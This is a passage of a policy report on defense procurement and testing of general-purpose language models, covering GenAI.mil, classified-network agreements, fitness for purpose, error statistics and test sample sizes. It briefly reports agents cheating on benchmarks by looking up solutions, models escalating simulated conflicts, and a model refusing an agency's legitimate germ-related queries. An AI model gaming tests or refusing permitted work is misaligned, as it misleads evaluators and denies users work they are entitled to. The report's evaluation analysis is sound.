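# What defense acquisition should require before adopting general-purpose language models

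## How armed forces came to buy general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text and can attempt almost any task a person can put into words, from summarizing a report to writing software. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build these models for the general market. Armed forces began to study them seriously in 2023 and now buy them for paperwork, intelligence analysis and the planning of operations. Most of what the public knows about these purchases concerns the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. (The executive branch has called it the Department of War since September 2025, and many official documents use that name, but only Congress can change it in law.)

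### The model and the system around it

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions. Current models get further training and often write out long reasoning before they reply, but they still generate it one token at a time.

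Language models usually choose words partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers, as can small changes in its wording. One right answer from a model therefore shows much less than one passed inspection of a rifle, which will normally pass again the next day. Testers have to ask each question many times, in many wordings, and report how often the model answered correctly.

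The basic training procedure also doesn't check statements against the world. It favors text that fits what came before, and a false sentence can fit as well as a true one. A model asked for the regulation on storing an unusual munition may cite a well-formed number that belongs to no regulation, an error engineers call a hallucination. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the output of such models as "convincing but not always correct", and the errors do more harm because they are convincing. Better models make fewer of them, but a reader who has seen fifty good answers may not check the next one. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial models, reminds its users to double-check everything, according to Joint Base San Antonio, a Texas installation that introduced the tool to its staff.

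A military unit always uses a language model as part of a system, which also includes standing instructions, data sources, tools, an interface and the people who type into it. GenAI.mil, as CDO Magazine (2026) describes it, adds file uploads, saved conversations, web search and retrieval-augmented generation. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in a set of documents and puts them into the prompt, the text that the model receives. Retrieval helps, partly because a user can compare the answer with the passage. But the software can fetch an outdated manual, and the model can misread a current one, so the War Department (2025) overstated the case when it said at the launch that retrieval and web search "ensure outputs are reliable". Because the other parts of a system affect the answers, the same model may do well in one system and badly in another, and it is risky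 to assume that a test result from one applies to the other. Some systems also make the model an agent, with tools and permission to take a series of actions without a person directing each one.

### Four routes to a model

A military can get a model from its developer, through a cloud provider, inside another contractor's product, or by downloading the weights. The routes differ in who controls the weights and who can read the prompts. Whoever controls the weights can change the model, replace it or switch it off. Anyone who can read the prompts learns what the military is working on and can also notice misuse.

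OpenAI has published part of its agreement for classified networks, which shows how the direct route can work. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the model runs only in the cloud, and the company will not put it on "edge" devices (hardware in the field). OpenAI also runs the filters and monitoring software around the model, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The developer therefore keeps control of the weights. OpenAI says it can independently verify whether the Pentagon respects its limits, which would be hard unless at least its software examined the prompts. It is less clear whether its engineers can open individual conversations. For the unclassified version on GenAI.mil, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that data will stay isolated in the government environment and that the company will not train its public or commercial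 models on it. These promises do not cover who can read the logs, so a buyer has to ask about that separately.

Under the second arrangement, a cloud provider hosts the model in its own data centers and rents out access, as Amazon Web Services (AWS) does through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* says that AWS runs the models in accounts that their developers cannot enter, and that it neither stores prompts nor passes them on. AWS's fuller documentation describes exceptions. A June 2026 version of *Data retention* lists a setting that shares prompts with the developer, and some models were available only with that setting on. By July, the European edition marked that setting as legacy and described another, under which AWS staff may read prompts because some developers require human review as a condition of access. These terms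 are for ordinary customers, and a defense contract can set different ones, but buying through the cloud does not by itself determine who reads the prompts.

An integrator is a contractor that builds another company's model into a system and sells the system. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified networks this way. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* dates the start to November 2024, when Anthropic formed a partnership with AWS and Palantir, a maker of data-analysis software for governments. Claude then ran inside Palantir's Maven toolkit. In such arrangements, the company hosting the model usually holds the weights, while the prompts pass first through the integrator's software, which adds its own instructions and data and may keep a record. The military may have no contract with the developer at all. If an answer is wrong, the fault could lie in the model, the integrator's instructions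 or the data, and up to three companies can blame one another.

Last, some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A military can run such a model on its own computers without showing its prompts to an outside company, and no company can withdraw the model. The military's own staff must then run the servers, add safeguards and decide when to move to a newer version. DW describes Reflection, a startup that signed with the Pentagon in May 2026, as a maker of open-source AI. But in a July letter to the secretary of defense, US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out that Reflection had not publicly released any model.

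### Buying something that already exists

A few procurement terms recur throughout this report. A requirement is a written statement of what the force needs. A solicitation invites companies to offer something that meets the requirement. The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign or change the contract, so a general who wants a product cannot simply order it. The program office manages the purchase, including its money, schedule, testing and delivery. A prototype agreement, in US law a kind of "other transaction", pays for an experimental version outside most ordinary procurement rules. If the prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production without a new competition.

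OpenAI's first large Pentagon award, in June 2025, was one of these prototype agreements. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, reproduces the Pentagon's announcement of a $200 million agreement. The sum committed was $1,999,998. The work was due to end in July 2026 (Breaking Defense, 2025), but an amendment has since moved the end date to June 2027. According to the public description, OpenAI is to develop prototypes to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". The description does not specify a task, users or an acceptable error rate, so nobody could write a test from it, though the agreement itself may well say more.

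When a defense ministry commissions a missile, it sets a range, a weight and a hit rate, a contractor designs to those numbers, and testers check each one before the ministry accepts delivery. A commercial language model, however, exists before any military requirement does. Its developer designed it for programmers, students and office workers, updates it on a schedule that suits those users, and has usually tested it on their tasks.

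Armed forces still have good reasons to buy general-purpose models rather than insist on their own. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, many times what the Pentagon was offering four companies together. A ministry that insisted on its own model would probably get a worse one, later. The Pentagon has complained that its old procurement process suits these models badly. The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, from its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), says that "hardware-centric" procurement hinders the continuous testing and maintenance they need.

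Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that independent assessment has long been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, and that wide commercial use is no substitute for it. She grants that research and experimental contracts may not need testing or a risk assessment, but says the 2025 awards were for critical national security work, whatever form the contract took. Her objection and the complaint about slow acquisition can both be right, because a process built around hardware can be too slow for software that changes every few months, and dropping it can still leave nobody responsible for finding out whether the software works.

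### From Task Force Lima to the classified networks

In August 2023, nine months after the release of ChatGPT, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to evaluate generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) and recommend how the Pentagon should use it. The task force found many possible uses, but also hallucinations, security weaknesses, a shortage of computing power and poor testing methods. According to the CDAO summary, leaders should "only deploy GenAI in situations for which it is well suited". The task force wanted test teams inside the pilot projects. It also wanted secure experimental platforms such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT to expand faster, so that staff would not paste sensitive material into public chatbots.

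The Pentagon closed the task force at the end of 2024, as the task force itself had recommended. Clark reported in *DOD's Chief AI Officer Launches Rapid Capability Cell, Frontier AI Pilots* that its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took over 15 use cases, from command and control to cybersecurity, based on the task force's findings. The Cell began with pilots on four of them.

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon turned to better-known companies. After OpenAI's award in June, CDAO (2025) announced agreements in July with Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop agents for "a variety of mission areas". Each of the four agreements had a $200 million ceiling, so the total would reach $800 million only if the Pentagon used every option in all of them. The announcement also described a "commercial-first approach" and listed existing ways to get access to models through integrators, including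 an Army workspace that ran on software from a company named Ask Sage.

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. The Pentagon cleared it for Impact Level 5, the grade for sensitive but unclassified information. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all personnel to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on August 31, 2026, months after announcing them.

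Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) gave the Pentagon's count as 1.1 million users in February. DefenseScoop (2026) reported 1.5 million in June, and Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July. The later numbers are harder to interpret. Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026) reported that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still put the total at 1.7 million in late September, with about half a million using generative AI nearly every day. One day after that report, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. Mazol may have been repeating the July count. Officials compare these numbers with an earlier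 figure of 80,000 generative AI users, but they disagree on whether it dates from December 2025 or from the start of the second Trump administration, eleven months earlier.

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI on its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Reflection, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), the chipmaker NVIDIA, and the cloud providers Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Their products may run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and at Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over limits on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026)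 reported that some of the eight were still finalizing their contracts, and that the announcements gave neither prices nor dates.

The War Department cited 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents as evidence that the effort was working. Warren objected that this measured only the quantity of use. The department's release also mentions tasks cut "from months to days", but it names none of them. Because the secretary has ordered everyone to log in, user counts are weak evidence of quality.

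In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the department must be more deliberate about making sure its models are "fit for purpose". In Harper's account, Stanley was talking about cost, because computing power is scarce and a model larger than the job needs wastes it. Warren had already raised the question of quality in a July letter, asking how the Pentagon chooses a model for a particular job and what tests it runs to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models on that job. Any defense ministry with access to these products faces the same problem of deciding what to require, of the supplier and of itself, before it adopts a general-purpose model.

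## Fitness for purpose

A system is fit for purpose when the buyer has evidence that it does a stated task for stated users under stated conditions, with errors the buyer can accept. A system that works well but hasn't been checked doesn't meet this definition. The same system can be fit for one task and unfit for another.

Buyers often accept general capability, security accreditation or legality in place of fitness for purpose, but a model can have all three and still fail at its intended task. General capability is how well a model does across a broad range of tests, most of them public. Security accreditation is an official's decision that a system may handle information of a given sensitivity. Legality means the law allows the use.

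Suppose a brigade headquarters wants to know each morning how many of its trucks are out of action. Six battalions send free-text reports, and a model reads them and adds up the trucks. The model is near the top of every public benchmark, the portal is cleared for this kind of data, and the use is legal. But four battalions report every truck that is currently out of action, while the other two report only those that broke down since yesterday. Even though the model adds the six numbers correctly, the total is too low every day. A clerk who had worked there for a month would know why. No benchmark could reveal the problem, because the battalions' reporting habits appear in no public text, and neither the security official nor the lawyer had any reason to ask about them. Comparing a week of totals with the trucks in the motor pools would reveal it immediately.

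US purchasing law draws a similar line. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchases, a commercial product normally carries an implied promise that it is fit for the ordinary purposes of such products. A separate promise covers the government's particular purpose, but according to the FAR's *12.404 Warranties* (2026), the government can rely on it only if the seller knew that purpose and the government relied on the seller's judgment that the product would suit it. A buyer who never states a purpose will therefore struggle to use the second promise. It is safer to write the purpose into the contract, because sellers in some markets exclude implied promises and the FAR mostly doesn't cover prototype agreements like OpenAI's.

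Weapons reviews also show the gap between legality and fitness. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether new weapons comply with the law of war. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write that Lavender and Gospel, two systems Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle have passed such a review. In their view, the main problem was that the army used them at a speed and scale that made it hard to comply with the law.

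### Writing a requirement that someone can test

Developers of older, single-task AI had to define the task whether or not they cared about safety. To build a system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, they needed a precise question, labeled examples and a count of the errors. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a study of British policing, points out that a general-purpose model removes this discipline. Creating a new application now takes one written prompt, and checking it becomes optional. The buyer therefore has to restore that discipline in the requirement.

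The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) tells test teams to get involved while others are still writing the requirements, and to make sure that each requirement can be tested both in principle and in practice. The guidebook also ties testing to the "concept of employment", the description of how a unit will use the system. It leaves the special problems of generative AI to future editions.

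Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025), in *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, describe a purchase that makes a good exercise. An agency wants small drones to search disaster sites. A language model inside each drone turns text messages from the operator into commands, and operators will mostly speak their messages and let software transcribe them. The agency can't inspect or alter the model, but it can test the drones before it commits to a large order. "The drone shall understand its operator" would be useless as a requirement. The agency could write something like this instead, with numbers that are only illustrations:

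| Part of the requirement | What the agency could write |
|---|---|
| Task | Turn each message into one of twelve flight commands, or ask the operator to repeat it |
| Users | Rescue workers with one day of training, including some with strong accents |
| Data | Messages transcribed from speech, with the transcription mistakes left in |
| Conditions | Wind, engine noise, a weak radio link, two people talking at once |
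| Tolerable errors | Wrong command: at most 1 message in 1,000. Needless request to repeat: at most 1 in 20 |
| Failure | The drone hovers, alerts the operator and accepts manual control |

Separate limits for separate errors are important because, under a single limit of, say, 2%, a supplier could deliver a drone that never asks anyone to repeat a message but flies the wrong way once in fifty messages. The data row also matters, since a drone that passes a test with neatly typed messages may fail with spoken ones.

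Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, offers a checklist for this work. It extends an idea from automated driving, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. For AI in general, Khlaaf lists the field of application, the people involved, the data and interfaces through which harm can enter, the groups that errors might harm most, and the assets at stake. She also separates what a system must do from what it must not do in the process. For example, an automated car must get into the correct lane before a turn, but it must not cross a lane line if that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. The drone's table still lacks a rule about what the drone must not do, such as fly below a minimum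 height over people, which should apply even when the operator's message is clear.

### Sorting intelligence reports

An intelligence unit receives 100,000 reports, of which 100 are relevant to its question. A model that catches 95% of the relevant reports and wrongly flags 2% of the others sounds like a good product.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
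| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged reports, or about 4.5%, are relevant. The false alarm rate is low, but it applies to a very large number of irrelevant reports. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, higher than the model's 98%.

The model is still very useful if analysts read what it flags. At three minutes a report, they need about 105 hours to read the flagged reports and 5,000 hours to read the whole collection. In 105 hours of reading reports picked at random, they would expect to find two relevant ones.

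The model becomes dangerous if people act on its flags alone. If every flag put a name on a watch list, and each report named a different person, 1,998 of the 2,093 names would be there by mistake. The model may also be the wrong tool where a single miss could do great harm, because nobody will open the 97,907 remaining reports, and one of the five missed could be the warning of an attack. Those five may also have something in common. If they are all in one dialect, the unit has lost a whole source without noticing, because the 95% average doesn't show the gap.

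The share of flags that are right depends as much on the mix of reports as on the model. Suppose another unit uses the same model, with the same error rates, on 100,000 reports of which 10,000 are relevant. It gets 9,500 true hits and 1,800 false alarms, so 84% of its flags are right. In the original pile, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.1% for even half the flags to be right, and confirming a rate that low takes a large test. A requirement for a sorting system should therefore state how rare the relevant reports are and what people will do with a flag.

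### The argument against general approval

If one model with fixed error rates can be good for one unit and bad for another, it is hard to see what a general certificate for it would mean. Critics of military AI have turned this into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Assurance is always relative to a stated use. A claim that a system is reliable means that it does some particular thing, in some range of conditions, with errors below some level.
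2. Test results support conclusions about untested cases only if someone can describe the range of cases that the tests represent.
3. A general-purpose model has no such range, because it will attempt anything a person can put into words.
4. So no set of tests can show that it is fit in general.

The first premise is ordinary safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare it with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness rules rather than certifying vehicles in general. The Pentagon's research and engineering office has put the second premise in writing. It says that comprehensive testing of very complex systems is feasible only when testers can describe the "performance envelope", because they otherwise cannot draw conclusions about the points between and beyond their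 tests. On the third premise, Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that general models had so many applications that their risks had become "intractable" to evaluate. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reaches a milder version of the same conclusion.

The second premise is the most open to attack, because armies routinely approve people without testing them on every task they will do. They commission officers after a course and some exams, and this mostly works. Similarly, a model that has done well on a thousand varied tasks will probably do well on the next one, which is a good reason to shortlist it. But armies have long experience of how officers fail and know roughly where to look. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures, so a model's success on familiar tasks is weaker evidence about the rest. General tests are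 better at ruling models out, since a buyer can reject a model for nearly every use if it can't follow simple instructions.

### Approving the use, and use creep

The usual reply accepts the whole argument and proposes approving systems for specific uses, rather than general-purpose models. Khlaaf made this reply herself in 2023. She wanted a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and thought it unproductive to wait until someone could evaluate general models for every conceivable task. A Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems (2025) likewise mentions "task-based certifications". In aerospace and nuclear power, engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for its intended use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that nobody can assess an AI model's safety apart from the system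 and setting around it. For targeting, Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* (2026) would extend testing to the data, the interface, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of operations.

Relins and Birks think the reply is falsely reassuring. A model's tendencies, such as its biases and its fluent justifications for wrong answers, carry over into every tool built on it, and a tailored interface only makes the tool look purpose-built. They add that open-ended writing has no agreed standard of correctness to test against. An intelligence summary can mislead because of what the model left out, even if every sentence is true. They want British police to pause operational use until better evidence exists.

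Their objection is strongest against open chat windows. An official can approve one as a "drafting assistant", but that doesn't change what people type into it. If a tool instead accepts one report and returns one of five labels, its use is bounded whatever model is inside, and testers can count its errors. Buyers who want to approve uses should therefore prefer systems that can do only what was approved, at least where mistakes are serious.

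People can start using even a well-bounded system for a purpose that nobody approved. Suppose a tool summarizes the week's intelligence reports for a staff officer, who wants the gist and can look up the originals. The buyer has accepted a small error in one summary out of twenty, which is reasonable for that job. One report says that an armed group "reportedly used the building until March", but the summary says that the group uses the building. The officer only wants to know which districts are busy, so the error does not affect him or her, and the summary goes into a shared folder. Two weeks later, a targeting analyst searches for the address, finds the sentence and cites it in a target nomination, the formal proposal to strike something. The software has not changed and nobody broke a rule, but an error rate that the buyer accepted for background reading now applies to a decision about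 whether to strike a building and potentially kill people.

Something similar happened on a larger scale with Project Maven, which began as a tool for analyzing video. Assaad and Dorsey describe how operators experimented with it until it became a targeting system. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a new function needs a new review. But somebody has to notice the new function first. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, investigated a US strike in Iraq in February 2024 that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, but a military spokesperson later said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had assisted in specific strikes. A force that can't tell whether AI assisted in its own airstrikes won't be able to trace a sentence from a weekly summary.

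So the reply works only for a buyer who controls where the output goes. At a minimum, each output should be labeled with its approved use, the system should log who opens and copies it, and targeting staff should have to consult the original report before citing anything with that label. These measures take time, and staff in a hurry will resent them.

### The case against commercial models in targeting and intelligence

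Heidy Khlaaf and several co-authors go further and doubt that commercial models should be used for this work at all. Yet Shoker and Dorsey report that US forces used language models to identify and prioritize targets in Iran in 2026.

Part of the case concerns where the models come from. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warns that commercial models contain personal data that an adversary could extract and use for targeting, and that they give attackers new ways into military systems. Their developers also cannot document every source of data and labor that went into them, as military systems normally require. The paper suggests that armed forces may need to keep their AI separate from commercial models. But it concedes that models built only for the military would still be inaccurate, so the rest of the case applies to this kind of model whoever makes it.

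Khlaaf and Myers West compare language models with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions. At the lowest level, the function may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. A model that was right 98% of the time would reach only the lowest level. Errors also build up when one AI system feeds another. If five steps in a row are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 77% of the time. In the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf gave an example from Gaza that the Associated Press had uncovered. A model translating intercepted Arabic rendered a word for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Someone caught the mistake in that case.

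Khlaaf's accuracy figures are the weakest part of her case. She told Democracy Now! that baseline reliability was 30% to 60%, and wrote in a 2026 statement that models often fabricate outputs "at a rate of 50% accuracy". Neither figure is tied to a specific task, though she herself argues that accuracy means little unless the use is specified. Current models do far better than this on many tasks. She also says that models are unlikely to solve problems outside their training data. That is too strong for today's models, but war produces many unfamiliar situations, and it is still hard to predict which ones models will fail in.

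Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has given the standard military answer, that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Khlaaf replies that people under time pressure tend to accept what the software recommends, so a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable to give advice. This doesn't follow in every case, since a reviewer with an hour and the original intercept can catch a bad translation. But Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate a target, and at that pace Khlaaf is probably right. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, likewise attribute the main failure to oversight rather than the technology. A buyer that relies on human review as a safeguard should measure how often reviewers fail to catch the model's errors.

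Others respond that holding back does more harm. Stiles and Netessine (2025), in *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, estimate that these tools could raise the Pentagon's labor productivity by as much as 17%, and argue that failure to adopt them already harms national security. Their estimate covers the whole workforce, most of which has no role in targeting, and it doesn't measure accuracy. A Pentagon claim that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise also omits accuracy. Shoker and Dorsey object that nobody has independently verified the figure, and that faster validation isn't necessarily correct.

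Khlaaf and Myers West refuse to use average human performance as a standard. A better objection to their position is that a commander who turns down the model still has to pick targets somehow, and human staffs also make fatal mistakes. It seems sensible to require both a fixed limit on errors and a comparison with the process the model would replace. The comparison could favor the model, but according to Shoker and Dorsey, public evidence so far that AI reduces civilian casualties is poor and contested.

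### Grading uses by consequence

Requirements should rise with the harm that a mistake can do before someone corrects it. A model used to draft training slides should therefore face less demanding requirements than one used to draft target lists.

| Use | What a mistake does | What to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting: letters, slides, routine forms | Wastes time or embarrasses the author, who can fix it | A stated task, a short trial with real users, an author who answers for the text |
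| Analysis: sorting, translating or summarizing reports | Misleads a reader who hasn't seen the original | Separate limits for misses and false alarms, tests on the unit's own data, links to sources, a log of where outputs go, spot checks of what the system discarded |
| Advice on force: target nominations, plans of attack | Can get the wrong people killed | Independent tests of the whole system at wartime pace, an error ceiling, a comparison with the existing process, proof that reviewers catch planted errors |
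| Agents that act: ordering parts, changing networks, sending orders | Takes effect before anyone reads it | Everything required for the most harmful action it can take, plus a fixed list of permitted actions, spending and time limits, and a tested way to stop and undo |

An agent's grade should depend on its permissions, so the last row isn't always the most dangerous. An agent that books meeting rooms can do little harm, but one that can send orders to units should be graded at least as strictly as advice on force, particularly since off-the-shelf models have often escalated simulated conflicts, as Khlaaf and colleagues note.

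Stiles and Netessine instead divide the Pentagon's work into "enterprise" functions, such as finance and supply, and "mission" functions, such as combat and intelligence, and score each process on factors that include its impact and risk. The scores are helpful, but the division can mislead, as they partly acknowledge. Supply counts as enterprise work, yet a wrong ammunition order can lose a battle. It is safer to grade a system by the most serious use its output can realistically reach. The weekly summary for the staff officer would then count as analysis only if something prevents its use in target nominations.

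Buyers who want a language model to advise on the use of force should also have to explain why a simpler tool wouldn't work. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that in many safety-critical settings the logical choice is a less complex model that engineers can analyze properly. A small classifier that recognizes one type of vehicle can't summarize a report, but testers can measure how often it is wrong.

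The requirements for the bottom grade have to be light in practice. If approval to draft a letter with a model takes two months, staff will paste the letter into a public chatbot, which is what Task Force Lima was trying to prevent. A week's trial and one page stating the task should be enough.

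## Testing a model before and after purchase

Buyers can decide how much evidence to ask for by grading a use by its consequences, and most of that evidence has to come from tests. A full test program has six stages: public benchmarks, a test on the buyer's own tasks, deliberate attacks, trials of people working with the model, an operational test of the whole system, and monitoring once units are using it. Buyers can skip most of these for a tool that drafts letters, but a tool that helps choose targets needs all six, because each stage can reveal problems that the earlier ones miss.

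CDAO set out much the same sequence in its 2024 frameworks, which started with the model alone, moved to the larger system and its users, and ended with operational testing. No single document has clearly replaced them for language models. The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing covers many of the same topics but leaves generative AI for later. Congress has also ordered a common framework for assessing models, which is discussed later with the US approval rules.

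Meanwhile, the Pentagon has tried to buy the testing tools it lacks. In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, its office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that runs any supplier's model through the same tests and scores the results. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the harness must favor no supplier, simulate failing networks and other battlefield stress, launch automated attacks, and compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reports that the program is named MYSTIC DEPOT and covers work up to top secret. The government also wants new benchmarks drawn from its own tasks, with protection against suppliers who try to game them. These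 are good requirements, but companies had only 13 days to respond, no award has been widely reported since, and GenAI.mil had already been open for three months when the request went out.

How much of this testing a buyer can do depends on the access the supplier gives it. In the Virginia Tech-led study that supplied the drone example, Chandrasekaran and colleagues classify purchases by how much testers can access and how often they can test. An agency that builds its own model has the training data, code and weights, and can test continuously. If it fine-tunes somebody else's model, it sees only the fine-tuning data and can test each time it retrains the model, every six months in the study's example. If it buys a finished model, it can't inspect the model's internals and may get only one acceptance test. Most commercial models fall in this last group. One test may be enough for a drone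 whose onboard model doesn't change, but a cloud model that the supplier replaces every few months needs more.

The study reviews existing research and practice and reports no new experiments. In their conference slides, Chandrasekaran and colleagues call current practice immature, with gaps in how to judge when a model has been tested enough and how to identify the ways it can fail.

### Public benchmarks and leaked questions

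A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a method of scoring the answers. It is cheap to run, anyone can repeat it, and it puts rival models on one scale, so it is a sensible way to cut twenty candidates to three. But it won't show which of the three can do a specific job for a brigade, such as counting its trucks. A single overall score also hides where a model fails, as the Virginia Tech slides point out, and good benchmarks for military work are scarce. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that both the Pentagon and Silicon Valley struggle to find out whether AI works in the real world.

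Public questions also leak into training data, because developers train models on text from the internet. A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers can score well by having memorized them. If a model can answer 70% of new questions of some kind, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 76%. A buyer comparing scores will choose it over a rival that scored 74% without having seen any of the questions, even though the rival is better.

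Agents can also find the answers during the test. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the real setting the test imitates. NIST found examples in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repair tasks. The real repairs are already on the internet, so an agent with web access may be able to look one up. NIST used an automated tool to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm each case, but it warns that the tool may have missed some.

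The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST program that grades models on data that nobody else has. A defense buyer has plenty of unpublished material of its own, but if the supplier can read the prompts, it has the questions after the first run. So the buyer should run its private test in the environment where it will use the model, under the same limits on who sees the prompts, and should replace some of the questions each time.

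### The buyer's own test and how many trials it needs

The best source of test questions is usually past work. For the truck report, a tester could take two months of battalion messages, have someone establish the true number of broken trucks for each day, and check how often the system's count matches. The test should use the same instructions, data and settings as the finished system. It should also include cases with no good answer, such as a day when one battalion sent nothing, to see whether the system reports the gap or gives a made-up number.

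The test should also check for refusals. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes the incident. The agency routinely asks about dangerous germs, so a short test with its own questions would probably have exposed the problem on the first day.

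Once the test is written, the buyer has to decide how long it should be. Suppose a system fails at a true rate *p*, and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%, so it solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the answer is roughly *p* = 3/*n*. With 300 clean trials, the buyer can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.1%, the limit on wrong commands in the drone example, takes about 3,000 clean trials. A demonstration in which the model gets all 20 questions right is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 14%.

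These numbers assume that the system never fails during the test. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and a buyer who wants to allow one failure and still claim "below 1%" needs about 470 trials. The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance and should not let the supplier retake the test until the system passes. A system that fails 3% of the time has a 22% chance of completing 50 prompts without a failure. Given five attempts, each with fresh prompts, it has a 71% chance of doing so at least once.

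Independence is the assumption that testers most often break. Writing 300 different prompts is hard work, so a tester may write 30 templates and produce ten versions of each by changing names, dates and places. If the model can handle one version, it can probably handle the other nine, so those nine add little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

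where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a template are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten prompts per template and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 prompts are then worth about 300/5.5, or 55, independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

Adding more versions of each template hardly helps. With 1,000 prompts from each of the same 30 templates, the tester would have 30,000 prompts worth about 60 independent ones. Adding templates works much better: 165 templates of ten prompts would bring the bound back to 1%. The correction is only approximate here, and testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because every result is the same. They have to take it from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautious value. A buyer can learn little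 from a supplier's report of "10,000 test prompts" without knowing how many of them were really different.

No sample size helps with conditions that the test left out, such as the engine noise in the drone requirement.

### One right answer and four

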